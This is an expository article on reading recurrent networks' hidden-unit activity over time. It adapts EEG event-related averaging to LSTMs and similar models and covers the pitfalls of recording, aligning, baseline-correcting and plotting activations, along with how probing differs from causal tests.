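# Reading Hidden-Unit Activity over Time in Recurrent Networks

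## Recurrent networks, hidden units and event-related averages

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time (a word, a slice of sound, a sample of a brain recording) and carries an internal state from each step to the next. This hidden state, written $h_t$ at step $t$, is a list of numbers, each the value of one hidden unit. A researcher can plot a unit's value over time, much as a physiologist plots the voltage at an electrode, and see how it changes around an event, which is a marked moment in the input such as a flash, a noun or the onset of a sound.

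The methods for reading such curves come largely from brain research, where scientists have had to extract small responses from noisy recordings since the 1930s. They carry over fairly well to networks. In a network, researchers can also change one unit's activity and run exactly the same input again, which is rarely possible in a brain.

### How the state changes from step to step

The simplest design is the Elman network, which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). It feeds the hidden units' values back to the hidden units at the next step:

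$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $W_x$ holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, $W_h$ holds the weights from each unit's previous value to every unit's new value, and $b$ is a constant offset. The tanh function keeps every result between −1 and 1. The weights and the offset stay fixed after training, so only the input and the state vary over time.

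A unit's value therefore mixes the present input with traces of earlier ones. For example, a network might have a single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.5, no offset and no input after an event. If the event pushes the unit to 0.4, its value drops to about 0.2 at the next step, then 0.1, and is near 0.012 after five steps. How long this decay takes depends on the weights, not on how long the event lasted. In a network with many units, a deflection can pass from one unit to others, so a curve that has returned to its resting level does not show that the network has lost the information.

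The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second stored quantity, the cell state $C_t$, and three multipliers called gates:

$$C_t = f_t \circ C_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t)$$

The sign $\circ$ means unit-by-unit multiplication. The network computes each gate from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate, for example, is $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, where $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$, the output gate $o_t$ and the candidate value $\tilde{C}_t$ have the same form with their own weights, except that the candidate uses tanh instead of $\sigma$. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell value is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate controls how much of the candidate is added to the cell, and the output gate controls how much of the cell value passes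 into $h_t$.

A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 37% of a stored value after a hundred steps, while one that stays at 0.5 preserves about 0.1% after ten. If the output gate is near 0, the cell can hold a value for a long time while the hidden unit's activity stays flat, so a plot of that activity can miss the stored value.

State-space models such as Mamba, which *Mamba* (2023) presents as fully recurrent, update their state by $h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$, without applying a squashing function to the sum. The current input determines a gate value, which sets both the decay $\bar{A}_t$ and the write strength $\bar{B}_t$. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) explain in *Beyond State Capacity* that a high gate value nearly resets the state in favour of the new input, while a low value preserves the existing state.

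### When the network gives its answer

A further set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output. For a yes-or-no question, the readout can be as simple as $y_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b_y)$. Interpretation depends on which time steps' outputs are used.

Some networks produce an output at every step, as a language model does when it gives probabilities for the next word after each word it reads. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an early study of such a network, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained an Elman-type network to predict the next symbol in strings from a small artificial grammar. They grouped the hidden states by similarity and found that the states encoded information about the whole path through the string, to the extent that it was useful for prediction.

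Other networks produce a decision only at the end of the sequence. In *Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues (2026) trained an Elman network with 50 hidden units on one-second brain recordings of 32 steps each. The readout formula gives a number at every step, but only the last, $y_{32}$, is used as the decision.

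In a network that answers at every step, activity at step $t$ can affect the output right then, through the readout, and later outputs through the recurrent weights. In a network that answers only after step $T$, earlier activity counts only so far as it changes $h_T$. For the Elman network the chain rule gives the size of that effect for a small change in the state:

$$\frac{\partial (w \cdot h_T)}{\partial h_t} = w^\top J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}, \qquad J_k = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_k^2)\, W_h$$

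Each matrix $J_k$ maps a change in the state at one step to the resulting change at the next. A unit with activation 0.95 has a factor $1 - h_k^2$ of about a tenth, so it passes on little of any change it receives. Over many steps, such factors can shrink an early signal to almost nothing, though strong recurrent weights can also sustain or amplify it. A slight shift that persists to the end may therefore decide the answer even when a tall peak in the middle of the sequence has no effect on it. Training does not correct for this when the error is measured only at the last step, because intermediate activity then matters only through its effect on the final state.

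Even at a step where the network produces an answer, the hidden state can change along some directions, which researchers call output-null directions, without changing the output.

### The event-related average

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The brain's response to one stimulus is usually too small to see among unrelated activity, so researchers repeat the stimulus many times and average the recordings.

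The classic setting is the oddball experiment, in which a rare target appears among frequent nontargets. *ERP CORE* (Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues, 2021), a public collection of standard experiments and data, includes one in which participants saw the letters A to E in random order, each a fifth of the time. In each block of trials, one letter was the target, and participants pressed a button to indicate whether each letter was the target or not. Each letter was the target in some blocks and a nontarget in others, so the shapes of the letters cannot explain a difference between targets and nontargets.

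For each letter, the researchers cut out an epoch, the stretch of recording from 200 milliseconds before the letter appeared to 800 milliseconds after. They subtracted the mean voltage in the 200 milliseconds before the letter (the baseline) from the whole epoch, so that all epochs start from a common level. Averaging the target and nontarget epochs separately gives two event-related averages. Subtracting the nontarget average from the target average gives a difference curve, in which everything common to both kinds of letter cancels.

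The P300, a positive deflection roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare target, is most of what remains in an oddball experiment. Its name gives only an approximate time. In the data of Kappenman and colleagues, the difference curve averaged 6.29 microvolts between 300 and 600 milliseconds and peaked at 409 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 milliseconds across participants.

The arithmetic behind averaging is short. Suppose that epoch $i$ contains the same response $s(\tau)$ at each delay $\tau$ after the event, plus background $n_i(\tau)$ that has a mean of zero, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and no relation to the event or to the other epochs. Then the average of $N$ epochs is

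$$\bar{x}(\tau) = s(\tau) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i(\tau)$$

Averaging $N$ epochs preserves the size of the response and reduces the standard deviation of the background from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. A 5-microvolt response is invisible in a single epoch if the background has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Averaging 100 epochs reduces that standard deviation to 1 microvolt, and the response stands out. Halving it to 0.5 microvolts takes 400 epochs. Zhang and Luck (2023) apply the same formula to real recordings by measuring the response in each epoch and dividing the standard deviation of those measurements by $\sqrt{N}$.

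In the *ERP CORE* data, nontargets were four times as common as targets, so the noise in the target average should be about twice as large as in the nontarget average. Kappenman and colleagues measured the noise by flipping the sign of every second epoch before averaging, which cancels the response and leaves the background. They found 1.383 microvolts for targets and 0.689 for nontargets, a ratio of 2.01.

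The formula depends on two assumptions that fail fairly often. The first is that the response occurs in every epoch. Fedorov, Levichkina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessment of a single trial impact on the amplitude* that responses in higher brain areas may appear only under particular conditions. An average of 1 microvolt could come from 1 microvolt in every epoch or from 5 microvolts in every fifth one. The second assumption is that the background is random with respect to the event. The American Society of Neurophysiological Monitoring warns surgical teams in *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring* that averaging does not remove non-random noise from operating-room equipment.

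The randomness assumption needs the most attention in a recurrent network. There is no electrode noise, and a trained network normally produces the same activity each time it runs on the same input. The "background" in a hidden unit is its response to the rest of the sequence, including what came before the event. This background averages out if the rest of the sequence varies freely around the event. But if flashes come at a fixed rhythm, or an article nearly always precedes the noun of interest, the response to the neighbouring inputs also lines up with the event, and averaging more epochs will not remove it.

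### Four claims about one curve

Suppose a hidden unit's average activity shows a clear bump after rare targets. Someone who says the unit "detects" targets could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **The unit responds to the event.** The event-related average must depart from its baseline by more than averages cut at arbitrary moments do.
2. **The unit responds differently to different events.** The difference curve must be large compared with the variation from epoch to epoch.
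3. **The event is decodable from the activity.** A separately trained classifier, often called a probe, must identify the event better than chance in epochs that played no part in its training.
4. **The output depends on the activity.** Someone must change the activity and observe a change in the output. One way is ablation, which replaces a unit's activity with a fixed or uninformative value. Another is activation patching, which copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another.

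A brain response can follow rare stimuli without being specific to them. Yang, Xiang and Huang (2026), in *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection*, measured a mean voltage of 3.54 microvolts after rare stimuli and 1.25 after frequent ones in the P300 window. Someone who looked only at the average for rare stimuli would have attributed all 3.54 microvolts to rarity. Showing a difference also tends to take more data than showing a response. Boudewyn, Luck and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Trials Does It Take to Get a Significant ERP Effect?*, simulated experiments by drawing subsets from a large set of recordings. They argue that enough trials for a stable average can still be too few to detect how an effect varies between conditions or groups. With small effects and few participants, going from 8 trials to 16 more than doubled the chance of a significant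 result.

A difference between averages can also be reliable but too small to decode single epochs well. Suppose a unit's mean activity differs between targets and nontargets by a fifth of the standard deviation across epochs. With 10,000 epochs of each kind, that difference is about 14 standard errors. Yet if the values follow a bell curve and the two events are equally common, the best possible threshold on that unit sorts only 54% of single epochs correctly. A hundred such units, varying independently, would together allow 84%. An event can therefore be easy to decode from the whole hidden state even when no single unit's curve shows a large difference. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on the pattern across electrodes. The classifiers distinguished rare from frequent stimuli above chance from 20 milliseconds onward, long before the P300, and their accuracy peaked at 0.82 at 410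 milliseconds.

The largest gap is between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. A probe has its own weights, so it may pick up information that the network's readout and later steps never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in a language model that is not recurrent. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the explicit distinction between decoding and use to amnesic probing, a 2021 method that removes the information a probe relies on and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A probe's performance turned out to be a poor guide to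 how much the task needed the information.

A network may also use activity that a probe decodes poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model, again not recurrent, that counts objects. In its middle layers, activity at the objects' positions influenced the count, although a probe could barely read the count from it. In the final layer, a probe read the count well from the same positions, but patching the activity there did not change the model's answer.

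Decoding and ablation can also identify different units in recurrent networks. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) could decode whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from an LSTM's activity even after excluding two units. But when they ablated each unit one at a time, only those two consistently reduced verb-agreement accuracy to about chance in the hardest sentences. This doesn't show that the network makes no use of the other units, since several may carry the same information, so that removing any one of them has little effect.

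Yarden and colleagues made all but the simplest of these measurements on Mamba models. They gave the models a name to look up, followed by a long phone book, with or without the word "target" as a flag before the right entry. The flag raised accuracy sharply and widened the difference between the average gate value at the right entry's digits and the average at other entries' digits. Probes could tell the right entry from the others within one or two layers with the flag, but only after nearly ten without it. The gate values reflected the distinction several layers after probes could decode it. These measurements did not establish that the gates mattered for the answer, so the researchers copied the gate values at the ten digits of the right number from the flagged run into the unflagged one. Accuracy rose nearly to the flagged level. Copying in the other direction lowered it to the unflagged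 level.

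## Recording hidden activity and plotting it

To plot a unit's activity over time, a researcher runs the trained network on each input sequence and saves the hidden units' activations at every step. This produces a table with a row for each time step and a column for each unit. The table is simple to produce, but mistakes are easy to make because activations matched to the wrong inputs look much like correct ones.

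### Which quantity to save

In an Elman network, one can record a unit's value $h_t$ or the sum that enters the tanh. If the sum is 2 after one kind of event and 4 after another, $h_t$ is 0.964 after the first and 0.999 after the second, so the difference is large in a plot of the sum but barely visible in a plot of $h_t$. Saving the sum helps show what drives the unit. The rest of the network receives only $h_t$, so $h_t$ is worth saving to find out what the unit passes on.

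Each LSTM unit has a hidden output $h_t$, a cell state $C_t$, three gates and a candidate value. A nearly closed output gate can hide a stored value from a plot of $h_t$ and can also make a response appear later than it occurred. Suppose an event raises the cell state to 1.5 while the output gate is at 0.05. The hidden output is then $0.05 \times \tanh(1.5)$, or about 0.05. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 and the network writes nothing new to the cell, the cell state is still 1.23 twenty steps later. When the output gate then rises to 0.9, the hidden output jumps to 0.76. The response would appear twenty steps too late in a plot of $h_t$, and someone might attribute it to whatever word or sound arrived at that moment.

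Gate values show how common such situations are. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured how often each gate in their LSTMs was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, so their cells kept stored values for very long periods. No output gate was consistently open or shut, so whether $h_t$ reflected the stored value varied over time in every unit. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found cell states easier to work with than hidden states. Their paper, *LSTMVis*, presents a visual tool of the same name that can display either.

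Software defaults can determine which values are recorded. PyTorch's standard LSTM layer returns the hidden output for every step but the cell state only for the last one, and it does not return the gates. A researcher who wants the missing values must run the network one step at a time or recompute them from the weights. As a quick check, the saved output gate times the tanh of the saved cell state should match the saved $h_t$.

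Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) calculated in *DeepBase* that saving one value per step for 128 units over 6.2 million characters takes 3.1 gigabytes, and saving all six LSTM quantities would take about 19 gigabytes. Their system avoids most of this storage by scoring units while the network runs and stopping once the scores settle.

### Matching each row to its input

MathWorks' MATLAB example *Visualize Activations of LSTM Network* contains an indexing error. The network has 100 hidden units and reads 12 measurements per time step. The code loops over the steps of one sequence with a counter `i`, stores the activations from each pass and draws the first ten units as a heatmap. But the line that runs the network passes `X(:,1)`, the first time step, instead of `X(:,i)`, so the network gets the same input every time. The older code on a Spanish MathWorks page, *Visualizar activaciones de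 redes de LSTM*, has the correct index.

With the faulty loop, the units' activity still rises and falls because each new state depends on the previous one, and it typically settles towards a steady level. The heatmap therefore doesn't show that the network never received the second time step.

To expose the error, one can change the input at a single step, say the fifth, and run the network again. In a network that reads only forwards, rows 1 to 4 must stay identical and row 5 must change. With the faulty loop, no row changes. If the first change appears in row 6, the code has probably stored the starting state as row 1. One can also apply the readout to the saved rows and check that the result matches the network's own outputs.

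In language models, "activity at a word" is also ambiguous. The network computes the state $h_t$ after reading word $t$ and uses it to predict word $t+1$, so a label on the plot could refer to either word. For example, Karpathy described in a 2015 blog post a unit that is active inside the double square brackets of Wikipedia links. A single bracket does not yet mark a link, so the unit cannot switch on at the first bracket, and a plot that showed it doing so would be misaligned.

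Between sequences, the researcher must decide whether to reset the state to its starting value. Without a reset, the first rows of each sequence contain traces of the previous one. If the data file groups sequences by class, a unit may then seem to distinguish the classes before the event has happened. The MathWorks code has no reset. This is harmless for one sequence on a freshly loaded network, but anyone extending the loop to the whole test set would need to add one.

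With continuous text, resetting the hidden state can erase information that a cell is still carrying. Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks with an error signal that reached back at most 100 characters, but they still found a cell that tracked a quotation for about 230 characters. Resetting the state every 100 characters would have erased what that cell stored.

Padding also affects which character each row corresponds to. Sellam and colleagues studied a network that completes database queries. It reads windows of 100 characters, with filler characters added when the query is too short. The units they plotted are inactive during the filler, so including those steps in an average would make any response look weaker. Where the filler comes first, row 10 does not correspond to the tenth character of the query.

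### Coloured text and the search for readable cells

The best-known pictures of hidden activity come from Karpathy and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They printed a passage and coloured each character by the value of $\tanh(C_t)$ in one cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed with every character. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened. The similar pictures in Karpathy's blog post show the hidden output instead, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

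Coloured text shows the input alongside a cell's activity, which makes it easy to guess what the cell tracks. Its weakness is that someone has chosen both the cell and the passage. Karpathy and colleagues had some independent evidence from comparing the LSTM's predictions with those of a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM did much better on characters that depend on distant ones, such as closing brackets in the code and line breaks in the novel, which come about every 70 characters. This shows that the network kept track of line position and open brackets, but not that it did so through the cells in the pictures.

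Most cells did not yield such pictures. Karpathy estimated in the blog post that "about 5%" of cells had learned something interpretable, and called many of the post's conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads information over a large hidden state. The 5% is one person's impression, with no stated criterion for what counts as interpretable, so it isn't a reliable estimate for other networks.

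Later work on other data ran into the same difficulty. In *Investigating the temporal dynamics of electroencephalogram (EEG) microstates using recurrent neural networks*, Sikka, Jamalabadi and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM to compress and reconstruct sequences of microstates. These are four recurring patterns of voltage across the scalp, labelled A to D, each lasting a fraction of a second. The researchers coloured 32 sequences by the activity of one cell at a time. Many cells were too complex to interpret by eye. Of the two simpler cells they presented, one seemed to respond to microstate A and the other to transitions into and out of C and D.

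They then averaged each cell's activity for each microstate and its change in activity for each kind of transition. For the first cell, only A had a positive average, which supports the visual impression. For the second, the averages pointed more narrowly to transitions between the pair A and B and the pair C and D. These averages include every occurrence in the chosen sequences, whereas a person looking at a plot tends to notice the striking ones. They do not show how many cells someone examined to find these two.

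### Searching for a pattern across many units

LSTMVis, the tool by Strobelt and colleagues, starts from a passage instead of a cell. The user selects a range of words, from step $a$ to step $b$, and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool finds all units that stay at or above the threshold throughout:

$$S = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$, the value of unit $c$ at step $t$, can be a hidden output or a cell state. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold just before or after the range. The tool then searches the whole dataset for other ranges where many of the same units are on, and lists the 50 best matches.

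In an LSTM trained on newspaper text, selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, which began with different words. Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool cannot confirm a hypothesis. Outside the tool, they computed the set of active units for every phrase in an annotated part of the text and found that the sets largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases. This follow-up matters because noun phrases are common, and a list of 50 matches means little without a count of the noun phrases in a random selection of similar length. The definition of $S$ also leaves out any unit that marks a phrase by going strongly negative.

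Single units with a clear meaning were rare in their text and biological data, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Such units were easier to find in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. Whether units are readable may therefore depend as much on how regular the data are as on the kind of network.

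*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* colours each word by the answer the network would give if the text ended there. For a network that reads only forwards, the colour represents exactly its output on the text up to that word. In one film review, the network's answer changes from positive to negative. The plot shows when the answer changes, but not which units cause the change.

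### Heatmaps and single traces

To show all the units together, Strobelt and colleagues first tried a heatmap with a row for each unit and a column for each time step. They gave it up because colour shows exact values poorly, large hidden states do not fit, and readers group neighbouring rows even though the order of units is arbitrary. They then drew each unit as a line, but this also became hard to read beyond about 500 units.

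Line plots of a small sample also leave the reader guessing what each unit does. Sellam and colleagues plotted four of their network's 500 units over the start of one query. One seemed to dip at spaces, another to mirror the first, and a third to be active within the words "FROM" and "table". They called these observations guesses. To check such a guess, they wrote it as a function, for example 1 for every character of a keyword and 0 elsewhere, and scored all units against it over the full test set.

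For repeated events, plotting the activity in every window behind the average is more informative than plotting the average alone. Oliva and colleagues did this for two units of their P300 network, with a grey dot for each window's activity at each step and an orange curve for the mean. A reader can see how far the target and nontarget windows overlap but, because the dots are unconnected, not whether the windows with high activity early on also have high activity at the end. Drawing a thin line for each window, or at least for a random subset, would show this.

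They also plotted the absolute difference between the target and nontarget averages for all 50 units. This removes the suspicion that the two units are exceptions, but noise alone keeps absolute differences from averaging out to zero. One session contains 120 target windows and 600 nontarget windows. If a unit's activity varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 and did not distinguish targets from nontargets, the absolute difference would still average about 0.04. The plot should either mark that level or keep the signs of the differences.

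### Selecting, rescaling and sorting

Choosing the best two units of 50 can produce a convincing figure even when no unit distinguishes targets from nontargets. In that case, if the units vary independently and the researcher tests each one at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least two pass is 72%. The best of the 50 will typically show a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, and searching over time steps as well makes false positives more likely. To guard against this, the researcher can choose the units on half of the epochs and plot the other half, where a chance difference will mostly vanish. The caption should give the number of units searched and the rule for choosing among them.

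Rescaling each row to its own maximum makes a unit that peaks at 0.01 look as active as one that peaks at 0.9. The practice comes from brain research, where neurons differ widely in how often they fire. For example, each heatmap row in *The Spatiotemporal Organization of Motor Cortex Activity Supporting Manual Dexterity* (2025) shows one neuron's average firing rate divided by its peak rate during movement. Hidden outputs already share a scale from −1 to 1, so there is less reason to rescale them. Unlike firing rates, they can also be negative, so dividing a unit that ranges from −0.8 to 0.02 by its maximum would give it a range of −40 to 1. Plotting the original values on a shared colour scale avoids this problem. If small responses matter, the researcher can rescale the rows and print each one's original peak beside it.

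Sorting units by the time of their peak is the most misleading step. Every row has a maximum, even if it contains only noise, so ordering the rows from earliest to latest peak produces a diagonal band, as if activity passed from unit to unit. In 32 steps of independent noise, the highest value lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so the band stands out. If the researcher has also rescaled each row to its own peak, the diagonal has the maximum colour in every row. Real hidden activity changes smoothly, which widens the peaks and makes the false sequence look more convincing.

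Splitting the data also helps here. Zhang and Zador (2023) plotted neurons' average activity on odd-numbered trials in the order of their peaks on even-numbered ones. Noise peaks at unrelated times in the two halves, so it no longer forms a diagonal, while a repeatable order remains visible. The resulting plot is noisier. *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events* repeated its analysis with such splits. The result stayed significant in all five subjects for a sequence of four events, but for the full five events it was significant at the 5% level in only two.

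Another control is to destroy the timing and repeat the sort. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* did this by randomly shifting each neuron's activity relative to the rats' behaviour. In the shifted data, the order of peaks during ten-second delays no longer predicted the order during five-second delays. For hidden units, the shift has to differ from epoch to epoch, because a single shift per unit would only move its peak, and sorting would restore the diagonal.

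The two halves must also not share any signal. In the recordings that Oliva and colleagues used, images appeared every 400 milliseconds and each window lasted 1,000 milliseconds, so consecutive windows overlapped by 600 milliseconds. Splitting by session avoids this overlap between halves, whereas putting odd windows in one half and even windows in the other would leave much of the same noise in both.

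## Aligning activity to events and averaging it

### From saved activity to a difference curve

Once each row of saved activity matches its input, a researcher can average a hidden unit's activity around an event as follows.

1. Mark the time step $t_i$ of every occurrence of the event. If the event lasts several steps, as a word does in a network that reads characters, decide whether the mark goes on the first step or the last.
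2. Cut an epoch around each mark, starting a few steps before it and running until the unit has settled again. Drop occurrences so close to the edge of a sequence that the epoch would be incomplete.
3. Continue as with EEG: subtract a baseline from each epoch (usually the unit's mean over the last $B$ steps before the event), average by event type and take the difference.

For a unit with activity $h_t$, the baseline-corrected epoch and the difference curve between event types A and B are

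$$e_i(\tau) = h_{t_i+\tau} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} h_{t_i-k}, \qquad d(\tau) = \bar{e}_A(\tau) - \bar{e}_B(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lag, the number of steps since the event.

Subtracting a baseline needs more care in a network than in a brain recording. EEG voltages drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the brain, mainly at the skin, so researchers nearly always have to subtract a baseline. A hidden unit has no such drift, and its activity before an event may already differ between event types if the context predicts which one is coming. In that case, subtracting the baseline hides the real difference before the event and adds a false one, with the opposite sign, after it. Plotting the uncorrected averages first is safer.

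Amplitude, peak time and duration summarise most curves. The mean over a window chosen in advance is usually a better measure of amplitude than the highest point, because noise pushes the highest point up. A rare event's average is noisier, so it tends to have a higher peak even when the responses are equal. Duration can be measured as the number of steps the curve stays above half its peak, or as the settling time, which *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) used to separate fast from slow cells in a 64-cell LSTM that read digit images as sequences. The paper also interprets high-amplitude cells as those that contribute most to the network's decision, but amplitude alone cannot establish that.

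### Variable delays

Averaging assumes that the response comes at the same lag every time. If the delay varies from epoch to epoch, the average is a blurred version of the response:

$$\bar{x}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(d)\, s(\tau - d)$$

where $s$ is the response and $p(d)$ is the share of epochs in which it comes $d$ steps late. Suppose each response is a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 3 steps, and the delay also varies with a standard deviation of 3 steps. The average is then a bump with a standard deviation of 4.2 steps and only 71% of the true height. The area under the curve doesn't change, so a mean over a wide window holds up better than a peak. If the delay varies more for targets than for nontargets, the difference curve dips in the middle and rises on both sides, even though every single response has the same size.

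Variable delays can also make one kind of response look like another. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a different moment in each epoch, its average climbs gradually. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports that 61.8% of the units in one agent had steadily rising or falling averages during the delays between stimuli. Sudden jumps are unlikely in that network because its state follows fixed linear dynamics between inputs. An LSTM's gates can open abruptly, so distinguishing a ramp from jumps at varying times requires looking at single epochs.

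Aligning epochs to an event closer in time to the response is a better way to reduce the blur than shifting each epoch so that its own highest point lies at zero. Shifting by the peak produces a sharp bump even from pure noise, just as sorting units by their peaks produces a pattern from noise.

### One timing agent, aligned to two cues

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to measure a time interval and reproduce it. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by moving its gaze. A "Ready" cue flashes, followed 10 to 100 frames later by a "Set" cue. The agent must then wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target, and it earns a reward if the two intervals match closely enough. The version with a 128-unit LSTM became nearly perfect at the task and also handled intervals it had not met in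 training.

The researchers summarised the LSTM's cell states by their first principal component, the weighted sum of the cells that captures the most variation. They averaged this component separately for each of the ten intervals and plotted the averages twice, once aligned to the Ready cue and once to the Set cue. In the Ready plot, the ten curves rise together, and each turns downwards when its own Set cue arrives. In the Set plot, the curves start at different heights, higher for longer intervals, and then fall. Each returns to its starting value after about the length of its interval.

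Each alignment shows one half of the mechanism clearly. In the Ready-aligned plot, activity rises the same way for all intervals, because the agent cannot know in advance when Set will come. In the Set-aligned plot, the level of activity at Set depends on the interval, so the state records the elapsed time. Together the plots suggest a counter that runs up and then down.

Pooling all the intervals into one average would have hidden much of this. For example, suppose an idealised counter gains 1 per frame until Set and then loses 1 per frame. Over the ten intervals, its average aligned to Set has a sharp peak of 55, but its average aligned to Ready is a broad hump that reaches only 37, at frame 70, when most trials have no cue.

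The plots are limited evidence for a counter. A principal component mixes all 128 cells, so the plots don't show that any single cell counts. Its sign is arbitrary, so "up then down" could equally be "down then up". Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights, and this agent learned the task just as well. They plotted activity only for the trained LSTM, so it is unclear how much of the counter comes from training. Averaging the untrained LSTM's activity in the same way would help answer this.

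A second agent had no recurrent part and therefore no memory, but the average activity of its hidden units also followed different courses for different intervals. It had learned to move its gaze along a fixed path after Ready, so the position of its gaze on the screen indicated how much time had passed. A hidden unit can therefore track elapsed time simply because the input does. The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the starting point between Ready and Set, so an internal counter is the better explanation for its activity.

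Aligning activity to the agent's own action can help distinguish further hypotheses. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) studies an agent that decides when to leave a patch of rewards, and aligns its LSTM activity to both entry and exit. If a fixed threshold triggers the exit, activity should reach the same level just before the agent leaves, however long it stayed. The activity curves seemed to start from a similar level at entry and converge before the exit, and in a number of units activity rose faster before early exits. An average aligned only to entry would have blurred this convergence, much as in the counter example.

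Networks can keep time with oscillations as well as counters. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) found strong oscillations in an agent's LSTM after the cue to start timing, with frequencies roughly matching the target interval. *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) found oscillations that restarted at the beginning of each trial. The restart matters because averaging across trials shrinks an oscillation whose starting point varies relative to the event. If the period is 8 steps and the starting point has a standard deviation of 2 steps, the average keeps only 29% of the oscillation's amplitude, and if the starting point is completely random, the oscillation disappears from the average.

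For something that lasts, such as an object on a screen, a researcher can also align activity to the offset, when the object disappears. *A neural network trained to predict future video frames* (2018) examined on and off responses by averaging each unit's activity over 25 objects. To separate the two kinds of response, a researcher needs objects that stay for different lengths of time. If every object stays for exactly 10 steps, a response 2 steps after an object disappears is also 12 steps after it appears, so the researcher can't determine from any alignment which event the unit is responding to.

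### What the previous event leaves behind

A unit may still be responding to one event when the next arrives. A one-unit network shows the consequences. Its activity follows

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

and the input $x_t$ is a pulse of 1 every five steps and 0 otherwise. An isolated pulse would lift the unit from 0 to 1, after which the activity would decay by a fifth at each step. In a long train of pulses, each one lands on what earlier pulses have left. The peak $P$ therefore settles where $P = 1 + 0.8^5 P$, which gives $P = 1/(1 - 0.328) = 1.49$. Four steps later, just before the next pulse, the activity has fallen to 0.61.

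| Steps after the pulse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated pulse | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Average, one pulse every 5 steps | 1.49 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Same average minus the value before the pulse | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The uncorrected average is too high by about half at every lag. Baseline subtraction makes it too low. The peak drops to 0.88, and the response seems to end after four steps, although 41% of it remains. The apparent duration, measured at half the peak, falls from 3.1 steps to 1.6.

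Steven Luck describes the same problem for EEG in LibreTexts' *Exercise*, using stimuli that come every 700 milliseconds. The tail of one P300 lies in the baseline of the next trial, and subtracting that baseline pushes the whole curve down. This is usually harmless if it happens equally in all conditions. Luck worried about comparing rare stimuli that followed another rare stimulus with rare stimuli that followed a frequent one, because a larger P300 on the previous trial might leave a larger tail in the baseline. Luck moved the baseline to a period before the previous trial, and the difference between the conditions remained. The earlier baseline added noise, because the voltage had more time to drift.

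The order of events can also cause such a difference in a hidden unit. Suppose that targets push the example unit up by 1 and nontargets by 0.5, still every five steps, and that a fifth of the events are targets. In a fully random order, the activity left over from earlier events is the same on average before targets and nontargets, so it cancels in the difference curve. But many experimenters avoid showing two targets in a row. Under that rule, the average value just before the event is 0.33 for targets and 0.38 for nontargets. After baseline subtraction, the difference four steps later is 0.24 instead of the true 0.20.

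How far apart events must be depends on how long earlier input affects the unit. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured this in LSTMs by running them on the same text segment after two different contexts. Once the shared segment begins, any remaining difference in a unit's activity comes from the earlier context. The study fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each unit's difference and defined the unit's timescale as the time the curve takes to fall to half its maximum. This measurement is useful before averaging because it shows which units are still affected by the previous event when the next one arrives.

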